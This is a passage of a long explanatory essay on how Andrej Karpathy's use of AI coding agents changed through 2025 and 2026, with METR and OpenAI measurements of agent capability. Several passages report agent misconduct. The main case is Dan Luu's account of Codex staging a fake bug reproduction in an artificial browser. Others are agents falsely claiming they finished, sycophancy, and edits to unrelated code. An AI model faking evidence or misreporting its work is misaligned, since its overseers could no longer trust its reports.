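From April to August 2025, Karpathy read and tested code a little at a time when he expected to keep and rely on it, and let the LLM run more freely when a failure would do little harm. Each of his accounts from these months contains some version of this contrast, so his April post about working carefully doesn't mean he had turned against the vibe coding he described in February.

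Karpathy's lack of skill may partly explain why he skipped reading some code, since he couldn't have judged it anyway. He tended to vibe code where he knew less. He couldn't program in Swift when he made his iPhone app, had little or no web development experience before MenuGen, and in August found agents most useful for languages he knew less well. But what he had at stake better explains why he treated unfamiliar code differently in MenuGen, where he mostly let it pass, than in his April workflow for code he cared about. There, he slowed down to learn unfamiliar functions from the documentation.

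MenuGen also shows how much Karpathy's approach depended on his own view of the stakes. He didn't count it as something "of actual importance", and for him the worst likely outcome was a bill from OpenAI or Replicate. A customer who paid and received no credits might have considered the stakes higher. He prevented that failure by checking Claude's work more closely than vibe coding requires.

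## Nanochat, written mostly by hand in October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, code that trains a small ChatGPT-style model from scratch and lets the user talk to it on a web page. He had worked on it for a little over a month and planned to make it the final project of a Eureka Labs course. He wrote nearly all of the code himself. His habits in August would have suggested using agents for the larger pieces and watching them closely, since this was code he cared about.

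### What nanochat does

In *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), the page that introduces the project, Karpathy told users to rent a computer with eight Nvidia H100 chips for about $24 an hour and run a single script. The script trains a tokenizer, which cuts text into the short pieces, or tokens, that an LLM works with. It then trains a neural network to predict the next token in a large body of text, trains it further to hold a conversation, and tests it. The run he reported took 3 hours and 51 minutes, or about $92 at that rate.

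The resulting model isn't very useful. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, called a sample conversation "almost coherent", and Karpathy said talking to the model was like talking to a kindergartener. The model solved under 8% of the problems on a school mathematics test and scored 31.5% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing would get about 25%.

Karpathy wanted nanochat's code, 8,304 lines in 44 files, to be short enough to read and clean enough to build on, with no "if-then-else monsters". He suggested that learners keep it open on one monitor and rebuild it on the other without copying and pasting. Because people were meant to learn from the code, it had to be easy to follow as well as run correctly, and it needed to be more readable than most software.

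### Why the agents didn't help

When someone on X asked how much of nanochat's code he had written by hand, Karpathy replied that it was "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)". He said he had tried Claude and Codex agents "a few times" and found them "net unhelpful". In the full reply, which a commenter copied to Hacker News, he guessed that the project was "too far off the data distribution", meaning too unlike the code the models had learned from.

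"Hand-written" here includes text that an LLM suggested. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview held a day or two after nanochat's release, Karpathy told Patel that autocomplete was still his "sweet spot" because it left him in charge of how the code was put together.

Karpathy told Patel that agents were good at boilerplate, routine code that programmers write much the same way every time, because the internet is full of examples. Nanochat had little of it. He called the code "intellectually intense" and said everything had to be arranged precisely. The agents kept misinterpreting it because they treated it as code written the usual way.

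His example was how the eight chips share their work. Each chip holds a copy of the model and trains on different text, so each one calculates a different adjustment to the model's numbers. The chips have to combine these adjustments, called gradients, or the copies will no longer match.

In an invented example, two chips each hold a copy of one number, which starts at 1.00. The first chip calculates a gradient of 0.2 and the second 0.4. The program averages them to 0.3, multiplies the average by a step size of 0.1 and subtracts the result from each copy, so both move to 0.97. Without the averaging, the copies would move to 0.98 and 0.96.

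Programmers who use PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, usually leave this to a ready-made component called Distributed Data Parallel (DDP), which combines the gradients while the chips are still calculating them. Karpathy thought he didn't need DDP, so he wrote his own routine and put it in the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the model's numbers. The agents kept trying to get him to use DDP.

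If an agent had added DDP and left his routine in place, both chips would already have a gradient of 0.3 when his routine averaged them again, and the result would still be 0.3. The model would train correctly, perhaps a little more slowly. But a student reading the code would find two mechanisms for the same job and have to work out which was necessary. As with the duplicate padding rule, someone who only ran the program could easily miss the problem.

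Karpathy also complained that the agents used outdated functions. He repeated his August complaint that they added too much error handling, when he was happy for nanochat to rely on a few assumptions. He could clean all this up, but he said the agents still weren't worth using.

Karpathy still found it slower to explain what he wanted in English than to start typing in the right place, and this would be true even if the agent made no mistakes. He had described the sidebar change in words to avoid looking for the right line, but in nanochat he knew exactly where each piece belonged.

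### How good his explanation is

Patel pointed out that the techniques in nanochat were probably all in published papers, and perhaps in public code too, so it was odd that the models couldn't add them. Karpathy answered that the models "know, but they don't fully know". He said they had some knowledge of each technique but couldn't fit it into his code, which had its own style and assumptions. By this account, nanochat was unusual mainly in how it combined familiar parts.

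Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, said he had noticed the same problem. He thought it reasonable for a model to assume that a programmer would use DDP, since almost nobody writes a replacement, but the models kept assuming it after being told otherwise. He also suspected that Karpathy held code to a very high standard and worked on problems that were unusually hard for LLMs.

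Programmers can too easily blame a model's failures on unusual code. One Hacker News commenter joked that it must be why the models had always been useless to him, and another replied that everything is off the distribution except to-do lists and interview puzzles. Karpathy's DDP example is specific enough to make his account plausible. But he had tried the agents only "a few times", and he didn't say how he had instructed them or estimate how much time he lost to them. His experience is good evidence that one expert found the agents of autumn 2025 unhelpful on one demanding project. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary business software, which contains far more boilerplate.

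Patel said that many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume AI will soon do AI research, and that nanochat suggested agents were worst at that kind of programming. Karpathy agreed, and said it was one reason he expected progress to take longer. By March 2026, however, he had an agent running experiments on nanochat itself.

### The dispute over "agent"

Karpathy's most quoted claim in the interview was that useful agents would take about a decade. He was objecting to industry talk of 2025 as "the year of agents", and by "agent" he meant something as capable as an employee or intern. He said the models weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle more than text, couldn't operate a computer well, and didn't remember what people told them. He based the estimate on intuition, having watched about 15 years of AI predictions. He thought the remaining problems were difficult but solvable, and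 said "it just feels like a decade to me".

He also used the word "agent" in a narrower sense. About a minute before he said that agents "just don't work", he called Claude and Codex "very early agents" that were "extremely impressive" and said he used them every day. The two remarks are consistent if "agent" means something different in each.

Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, replied using the narrower sense, in which agents had already arrived. He had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before, but he agreed that agents able to replace a human worker wouldn't come that year. Mowshowitz thought the year-of-agents claim was defensible for coding, but more confusing than helpful even there. A decade seemed far too long to him unless Karpathy's "agent" meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karpathy defines as a system that can do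 any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. The Information also read the claim broadly, as a forecast about automating entire jobs.

The difference in definitions doesn't explain why Karpathy found Claude Code and Codex unhelpful for nanochat, since both were coding agents by Willison's definition. Such tools could be good at many jobs and still fail at this one.

### His clarification

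Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, quoted one chief executive who said that if the interview didn't pop the bubble, nothing would. Karpathy then explained himself in a long post on X, writing that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". His forecast sounded pessimistic only compared with the much shorter ones common in Silicon Valley.

In the same post, as quoted by TechStory, he said his criticism was about "overshooting the tooling w.r.t. present capability". Companies were building products for models that didn't exist yet. According to *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Agents Are Not There Yet* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he described an industry living in a future where autonomous programs write all the code together "and humans are useless".

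*As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) quoted Karpathy's wish for an LLM that would "make fewer assumptions" and ask when it wasn't sure. He wanted to become a better programmer along the way, rather than be handed "mountains of code that I'm told works". In the DDP problem, for example, an agent could have asked why DDP was missing and learned the answer in one sentence, although it would also have had to remember it.

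This is close to the careful routine he had described in April. Roytburg also quoted him warning that if the industry handled this badly, "mountains of slop" could build up across software, with more security breaches.

### Whether he had given up vibe coding

Gizmodo's *Even the Inventor of Vibe Coding Says Vibe Coding Can't Cut It* reported that Karpathy had written nanochat by hand, "vibes be damned". Slashdot's headline, *OpenAI Cofounder Builds New Open Source LLM 'Nanochat'*, continued "and Doesn't Use Vibe Coding". Slashdot quoted his reply on X but stopped just before his guess about why the agents had failed.

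The headlines were partly right. Agents couldn't do what Karpathy needed on a serious project, and Gizmodo noted that he hadn't necessarily written the code by hand out of preference. His experience was also evidence against the claim that vibe coding could already replace skilled programmers. But he hadn't made that claim, and writing nanochat by hand was consistent with his remark in March that he rarely vibe coded all the way.

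He told Patel that he had also "partially vibe-coded" the part of nanochat that writes a report at the end of each training run, because it was mostly boilerplate and nothing important depended on it. A faulty report could mislead a user about how good the model was, but it wouldn't damage the model.

The other part was the tokenizer, which he rewrote in Rust, a fast programming language that was fairly new to him. A tokenizer of this kind starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the pair that most often appears together. If "t" and "h" are the most common pair, they become "th", which may then join with "e". Karpathy already had a Python version that he fully understood, so he could give both programs the same text and compare the results, and he said these tests made him feel safer.

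These tests could replace much of the reading. They would immediately expose a wrong join in ordinary text, though they might miss an odd case he hadn't included and couldn't show whether the Rust was well written. On the project's page he said that he hadn't put much work into tests for nanochat but that some existed, "especially for the tokenizer", so his testing was most thorough for code he was less able to judge by reading.

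### The December review

Karpathy was much more enthusiastic about vibe coding in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, which he published on 19 December. He wrote that AI had become good enough that year to build "all kinds of impressive programs simply via English". He thought this let people who couldn't program make software, and let professionals make software they would otherwise never have bothered with. Besides MenuGen, he listed several small apps he had vibe coded because he wanted them to exist. He had also vibe coded whole programs to find a single bug, since code was now "free, ephemeral, malleable, discardable after single use".

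Only code that nobody has to maintain, like those debugging programs, can be "free" in this sense. Karpathy wanted nanochat to last and wanted people to study and extend it, so most of the effort went into making the code worth reading. His praise for disposable code is therefore consistent with his refusal to use agents for most of nanochat.

The review and the October statements differ more over the tokenizer. In October he mentioned "a bit of vibe coding" while writing some of the Rust. In December he wrote simply that he had vibe coded the tokenizer, which saved him from using an existing library or learning Rust to that level. The October account is probably more exact, since he gave it days after finishing the work and in answer to a direct question. Rust made up only 4.5% of the code in a late-October copy of nanochat, by GitHub's count, so "basically entirely hand-written" would be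 a fair description even if an LLM wrote all the Rust.

The review suggests another reason why the tokenizer went well. Karpathy described a type of training that became a major stage in 2025, in which LLMs practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code puzzles. He thought their abilities "spike" around such problems. A tokenizer's output is verifiable in this way, but the readability of a teaching program mostly isn't. Karpathy didn't apply the idea to nanochat, and public Rust code is also plentiful, so it's unclear from the tokenizer which explanation matters more.

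His use of "agent" had changed too. He called Claude Code the "first convincing demonstration" of an LLM agent and described it as combining tools and reasoning in a loop, which is essentially Willison's definition. He still thought it made more sense for agents to run on a developer's own computer, "hand in hand" with the developer, than in swarms in the cloud. This was consistent with his October complaint that companies were building too far ahead of the models.

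The tone is harder to reconcile. In October he had said the industry was pretending that the models' work was amazing when "it's slop". Some of the difference comes from the subject, since he was discussing agents on difficult code in October and small apps in December. But he later said he had switched to agents that same December, a change that podcast host Rob Wiblin called a complete reversal. The review may already reflect better tools, although the projects it lists came from throughout the year.

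Karpathy was stricter about vibe coding when it came from other people. In late October he was looking for a volunteer to help run nanochat, with duties that included "rejecting vibe coded PRs" (pull requests). He had vibe coded part of the project himself, but he had a reference version to test that part against and would have to fix it if it broke. If a stranger submitted unread code, Karpathy would have to read it himself. Under a later version of the project's rules, hosted by Mintlify, contributors were asked to declare any parts with a substantial LLM contribution and any code they hadn't written personally. They could still use an LLM, and reviewers would know which parts to check more closely.

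## The switch to agents in December 2025 and the evidence for it

In October 2025 Karpathy found agents unhelpful for nanochat. By the end of January 2026 he said they were writing most of his code, and in February he claimed that coding agents in general had started working in December. He reached that claim over three posts, and his explanation changed along the way.

### Three posts in two months

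Karpathy published the first post in late December, and Business Today (2025) reported it on the 28th. He wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026) reprinted the full text, which listed sixteen things programmers now had to master, from subagents and permissions to plugins and slash commands. He thought he could be "10X more powerful" if he combined them properly, and he blamed his failure to do so on a lack of skill.

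Karpathy wrote that the tools had become available "over the last ~year" and that he hadn't yet learned to use them. He didn't mention a breakthrough in December. A programmer in that position could improve suddenly just by learning the existing tools, without a new model.

In his notes of 26 January, Karpathy estimated that he had gone from 80% manual coding in November to 80% agents in December, with "edits+touchups" making up the rest. He called this the biggest change to his workflow in roughly two decades of programming, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He now gave the models much of the credit, saying that agents, Claude and Codex in particular, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

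The ratio could have reversed because Karpathy wrote less code by hand or because agents added more to what he wrote. Suppose he wrote 800 lines by hand in November and took 200 from agents. The ratio would reverse in December if he wrote 200 lines and took 800 from agents. It would also reverse if he still wrote 800 and took 3,200 from agents, adding a lot of software he wouldn't otherwise have written. He said that the main effect was being able to do more, not working faster, which fits the second case. But his phrase "edits+touchups" suggests that he had also stopped writing much from scratch.

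Addy Osmani, who had complained about the loose use of "vibe coding", doubted that the reversal would extend to everyone's work. He wrote in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* that it might apply more to new or personal projects than to existing software.

Karpathy made his broadest claim on 25 February, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. He wrote that programming had changed "specifically this last December" and not gradually. In his opinion, "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". That sentence opens with a qualifier, "There are a number of asterisks", though gu-log admired him for using none.

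He named some of those asterisks later in the post. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* quotes him as saying that agents still needed a person's direction, judgement, taste and oversight, along with hints and ideas. They also worked best on well-specified tasks with results that someone could test. With those conditions, his claim that an experienced person could now hand an agent a long, testable job and usually get it back finished is much narrower than "agents work" and easier to believe.

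### The home-camera dashboard

Karpathy's example was a web page that would analyse video from his home cameras. He wanted to run the model on his own DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer for AI work. He gave a coding agent the machine's local address, a username and a password, and told it in a single message to:

1. log in and set up SSH keys, which allow later logins without the password;
2. set up vLLM, a program that runs a model so that other programs can use it;
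3. download Qwen3-VL, a model that interprets images and video, and measure its performance;
4. create an address where other programs could send video for analysis;
5. build a basic web dashboard;
6. test everything;
7. register it all with systemd, the part of Linux that starts programs and keeps them running;
8. save notes for itself and write him a report.

The agent worked for about 30 minutes. It ran into several problems, looked up solutions online, tried different approaches, fixed its mistakes and came back with the report, all without Karpathy stepping in. He said the same job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

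Karpathy's instruction was short, but it took expertise to write. He chose the model, the program to run it and the way to keep it running, which left the agent few large decisions. "It's not magic, it's delegation," he wrote. When someone asked how beginners would fare, he replied that people go faster if they can be explicit and know what is hard and what is easy.

The project also suited an agent. MenuGen had taken him a week largely because he had to click through other companies' settings pages. The dashboard ran on a computer he owned, and the agent could do every step by typing commands. Building it mostly meant connecting widely used programs, the kind of routine work he already thought agents were good at in October. Because the dashboard was a different kind of task from nanochat, some of the contrast between his October and February verdicts comes from the task.

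He described no check of his own. The agent both ran the tests and reported the results, which is weak oversight if the agent is wrong or misleading about its own work. The programmer Dan Luu describes such a case from mid-2025, involving an older OpenAI model, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. Luu asked Codex which change had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it gave him a convincing video of the feature working before one change and failing after it. When he tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure.

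Karpathy also gave the agent his password, which let it do whatever his account could do on that machine. It was also reading web pages, which might have contained bad advice or text written to mislead an agent. He didn't tell it which files or settings to leave alone. The finished system would handle video of his home, and a dashboard can pass every functional test and still be open to anyone on the network. The risk fell mostly on his own household, though, and he had always checked less when a failure would mainly affect him.

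The dashboard is one success, and Karpathy didn't say how many similar jobs had failed. He had pointed out on a slide in June that a demo only has to work once.

### Quality, coherence and tenacity

Karpathy attributed the change to the models' "significantly higher quality, long-term coherence and tenacity". Higher quality means that each piece of work is more likely to be right. An agent with better long-term coherence still follows its early decisions late in the job. For example, if it sets up the video service at one address in step 4, it has to use the same address when it builds the dashboard in step 5. If vLLM won't install, a tenacious agent reads the error and tries another way instead of giving up or falsely reporting that it has finished.

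All three make a long job more likely to succeed, and small improvements at each step can make a large difference overall. If a job has 20 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the job succeeds 36% of the time. If each step has a 99% chance, it succeeds 82% of the time.

That could change a programmer's habits abruptly even if the models improve smoothly. Suppose a job takes two hours by hand, and delegating it to an agent takes 30 minutes of instructing and checking. If the agent fails, the programmer spends an hour working out what went wrong and then two hours doing the job by hand, so a failure adds three hours.

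| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 20 are right | Longest job with about even odds | Average time if delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 14 steps | 145 minutes |
| 96% | 44% | 17 steps | 130 minutes |
| 97% | 54% | 23 steps | 112 minutes |
| 98% | 67% | 34 steps | 90 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps | 63 minutes |

A programmer who wants to save time should do every job like this by hand at 96% but delegate every one at 97%. A one-point improvement in the model therefore moves the share of these jobs he gives to agents from none to all. If much of Karpathy's work was near that threshold in November, a modest improvement could have raised the share he gave to agents from 20% to 80%.

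Tenacity can produce the whole gain even if first attempts don't improve. An agent that gets 5% of its steps wrong, but notices and repairs four out of five of those mistakes, leaves only 1% wrong, which puts it in the bottom row of the table.

These times and percentages are invented, and real failures aren't this evenly spread. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 repeated attempts at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Trying again doesn't help if a task contains a step the model can't do. The calculation shows that Karpathy could have had this experience without a sudden improvement in the models, but only evidence about the models themselves can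 show whether there was one.

### The models of November and December

Several companies released stronger models within a few weeks. zeroshotpress' *The November Revolution* dates the release of xAI's Grok 4.1 to 17 November and Google's Gemini 3 to the next day. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and a coding version of it that month, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 in December. Willison (2026) wrote in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that the title of "best" model passed between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google five times, though he admitted that people judged this mostly on vibes.

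Martin Fowler, the software engineer who had defended the narrow meaning of vibe coding, singled out Opus 4.5 used with Claude Code. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) also suggested that people noticed the change around the end of the year because the Christmas break gave programmers who were normally too busy a couple of weeks to try the new models. If he is right, the December date partly reflects when people had time to try them.

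Karpathy's later account also supports a switch in December. In his April 2026 talk, quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said that over the December break he kept asking for more and the results kept coming out fine. He added, "I can't remember the last time I corrected it." That seems inconsistent with his January notes, in which a fifth of his December work was edits and touch-ups. The January figure is probably more reliable, since he wrote it within weeks and the April remark is a story told to an audience.

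### METR's measurements of task length

METR's measurements are the best independent check on whether the models improved suddenly. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's time, and the agent is usually several times faster when it succeeds.

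*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which are close to what Karpathy called quality and tenacity. By August 2025 the growth had sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put that year's doubling time at around 135 days and saw no very large jumps.

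GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The figures for the next two Claude models in the table below come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last column shows what the horizon would have been if it had kept doubling every 135 days, starting from GPT-5.

| Model | Release | Measured 50% horizon | Horizon on the 2025 trend |
|---|---|---|---|
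| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | (starting point) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | About 4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | About 6 hours |

Opus 4.5 was about an hour above the trend, which is too small a gap to count as a jump, especially as METR enlarged its set of tasks around that time. Opus 4.6 was further above, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the trend. Karpathy had also switched to agents before Anthropic released it. The set contained few very long tasks, so Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. But she took it as a sign that her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 was much too low.

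The trend is more reliable than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. These measurements are too imprecise to detect a modest jump in a single month, so they don't rule one out.

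Equal multiples on METR's scale aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The progress between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 was in the harder range, so it was a real gain in ability even though it was close to the trend.

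A 50% chance of success is also low for someone deciding whether to walk away from the keyboard. On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes. METR's tasks, much like Karpathy's dashboard, are also tidier than most jobs, because a computer can score them and they need no knowledge of a particular company or code base.

### METR's speed trials

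METR also measured whether AI makes programmers faster, which is closer to Karpathy's claim. Its first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. According to Domenic Denicola, a participant, the analysis adjusted for difficulty using the developers' advance estimates of how long each task would take. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

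The METR trial ended months before December, so it doesn't contradict Karpathy. Its result is consistent with his view that the earlier tools weren't good enough for demanding work. The trial is also a reason for caution about his figures, because it found that developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change.

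METR itself called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup. Some developers refused to join the study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

Leaving out a few tasks like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and three that take 20 hours each by hand but two with AI. The whole list takes 88 hours by hand and 34 with AI. If he holds back the three long tasks, the trial will show no speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR concluded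 that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the same data and estimated speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer, compared with about 6% overall. Even the top of that range is far below the tenfold gain Karpathy had imagined in December. The trial can't show when the change happened, because METR started collecting data months before the new models came out and its estimates combine the whole period.

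### When agents started working for other programmers

Many programmers described a change like Karpathy's but dated it differently. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, made the change about six months earlier. *A Year Of Vibes* (Ronacher, 2025) quotes his June 2025 announcement that he now used Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and works for Anthropic, said in early 2026 that agents had written all of his code for more than two months. Luu had been using AI fairly heavily since November, despite the faked bug. Fowler quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming, and only noticed later.

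Max Woolf is a more useful witness because he was sceptical at first. Willison wrote in *10 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”* that Woolf gave agents increasingly ambitious projects, from small programs that collected YouTube data to a version of scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library. Willison described Woolf's post as one of a genre announcing that agents got good in November. Programmers who tried the same models and noticed no improvement had less reason to write about it, so the number of these posts is weak evidence of how common the experience was.

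John Langford's account goes against Osmani's doubt about existing software. Langford, a machine-learning researcher, used Claude to work through about 150 issues for a new release of Vowpal Wabbit, a code base he knew well. In *Agentic Coding Ascension Notes* he put the gain at ten to a hundred times what he could do alone, which he said was significantly more than other people were seeing. Like Karpathy, he was an expert estimating his own output.

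In early January, Willison (2026) offered the explanation that best fits the evidence. He thought GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 were one of those moments when models get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". The step calculation shows the same effect, with a small improvement changing what is worth delegating. This also explains why the dates differ. Ronacher's projects, or his tolerance for mistakes, could have put the line lower for him than for Karpathy, so that the June models were already good enough.

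If the models had suddenly leapt ahead, most people should have switched at about the same time, and the leap should have stood out more clearly in METR's measurements. Many accounts do cluster between November and January, so Opus 4.5 may have been a somewhat bigger step than usual. But several companies had released better models at almost the same time, just before a holiday, which would produce a cluster anyway. Karpathy was probably right that agents became useful for his work that December, but his claim that progress wasn't gradual fits the experience of using them better than it fits how the models improved.

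### Where matters stand in late 2026

The models have kept improving quickly since. On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. The best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Results were much worse where a computer couldn't check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the tests useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026). Karpathy's condition that the work should be testable still mattered nine months after he stated it.

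OpenAI has published figures on agents doing real work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November a second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gave the main results:

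| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated it at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Agents have improved a lot by this measure, but they are far less reliable than METR's horizons suggest. In October 2026 they finished a little under half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, roughly the share of METR's tidier tasks of that length that GPT-5 finished in August 2025. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger gap at 80% success. He estimated that by September the best models should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks, 133 times their horizon of about 12 minutes on real work at OpenAI. He derived the longer horizon from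 a different capability score instead of measuring it directly, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

In March, just after Karpathy wrote that agents "basically work", agents at OpenAI were finishing fewer than one in four research tasks of two to four hours unaided. Research code at an AI company is probably harder than a home dashboard, and a task that needed even one hint would not have counted as finished. Karpathy could still have said that an agent that needed a hint worked, since he wrote in the same post that agents needed hints.

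## Agentic engineering, the name and the working method

Karpathy switched to agents in December 2025, but he still didn't trust them with code he cared about. In his notes of 26 January 2026, he listed their errors and gave advice on directing them. Nine days later, he proposed the name "agentic engineering" for professional work of this kind.

### The errors he still saw

bigwheels (2026) opened a Hacker News discussion of the notes, where a commenter copied out the passage on errors. Karpathy wrote that agents no longer made simple syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which a computer reports at once. They now made "subtle conceptual errors that a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev might do".

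Most often, the agent made a wrong assumption, didn't mention it and kept building on it. If a page has two sidebars and the owner asks for less padding in "the sidebar", the agent has to pick one, and the owner will soon see if it picked wrong. The owner is much less likely to notice an assumption that customers use the same email address everywhere, like the one in MenuGen's payment code. Osmani warned in his newsletter, addyo, that a team might discover such a mistake only five pull requests later, when a lot of other code depends on it.

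Karpathy also complained that agents didn't ask for clarification, point out contradictions, explain tradeoffs or push back. He had wanted most of this in October, and his complaint about overcomplicated code went back to August. By his account, then, the models that won him over in December were better at finishing long jobs but still had many of the same faults.

In his example of the bloat, an agent would write 1,000 lines, he would ask whether it couldn't just do something simpler, and it would reply "of course!" and cut the code to 100. At the ten lines a minute assumed earlier, asking saves him 90 minutes of reading. But he has to know for himself that 100 lines are enough, because he also found agents "a little too sycophantic", and a sycophantic agent might accept a bad suggestion just as readily.

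Agents also changed or deleted comments and code unrelated to the task, as if they disliked or didn't understand them. A test of the requested feature could easily miss these edits, but a programmer reading the diff would see them.

Karpathy had made "a few simple attempts" to prevent all this with CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, but the errors continued. Plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything, helped somewhat. His main remedy was to supervise the agents closely. If people actually care about the code, he advised, they should "watch them like a hawk, in a nice large IDE on the side". He kept a few Claude Code sessions on the left of his screen and the IDE, a full code editor, on the right, where he viewed the code and edited it by hand. He thought it was too early to give up the editor or to run swarms of agents.

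In March 2025, Karpathy told Willison that he usually looked at the code. He was still doing so in January 2026, though he didn't say whether he read every line. He called the agents "a net huge improvement" despite their faults.

Karpathy's remedy only works if he can still judge code, and he had noticed he was starting to lose the ability to write it by hand. He considered reading and writing separate abilities, since a reader doesn't have to remember every detail of the syntax. That is plausible, but he had been working this way for only a few weeks. Osmani accepted the distinction but still worried that reviewing could turn into rubber-stamping. He had skimmed the code for a feature Claude wrote, merged it because the tests passed, and three days later couldn't explain how it worked.

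Karpathy also expected other people's agents to produce a flood of low-quality material on GitHub, social media and elsewhere, and said he was "bracing for 2026 as the year of the slopacolypse". The Decoder quoted him describing the code as "almost right, but not quite". Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, did not expect a slopacolypse because he thought models would get better at writing clean code and repairing old code. In the meantime, he suggested having the model review its own work in a fresh session. His employer sells that model, so he had a commercial reason to be optimistic.

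### Goals instead of instructions

Karpathy's main advice in the notes was "Don't tell it what to do, give it success criteria and watch it go." Instead of choosing the steps, the person describes a check that can pass or fail, and the agent keeps trying until it passes.

For the sidebar, an instruction might be to find the padding rule and change 32 pixels to 16. A criterion might be a test that opens the page in a browser, measures the gap, and passes only if the gap is 16 pixels and nothing else on the page has changed size. Karpathy suggested connecting agents to a browser for work like this. If an agent edited a value shared with other parts of the page, the test would fail because those parts had changed size too, and the agent could undo the edit before the owner saw it.

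This shifts some of the checking in the loop Karpathy described in June 2025 from the person to a test. Suppose an agent needs ten attempts and a person takes five minutes to check each one. Checking all ten takes 50 minutes, but if a test rejects the first nine, the person spends only five minutes checking. The person also has to write the test, or at least make sure it is right, so the method saves the most time on jobs that need many attempts.

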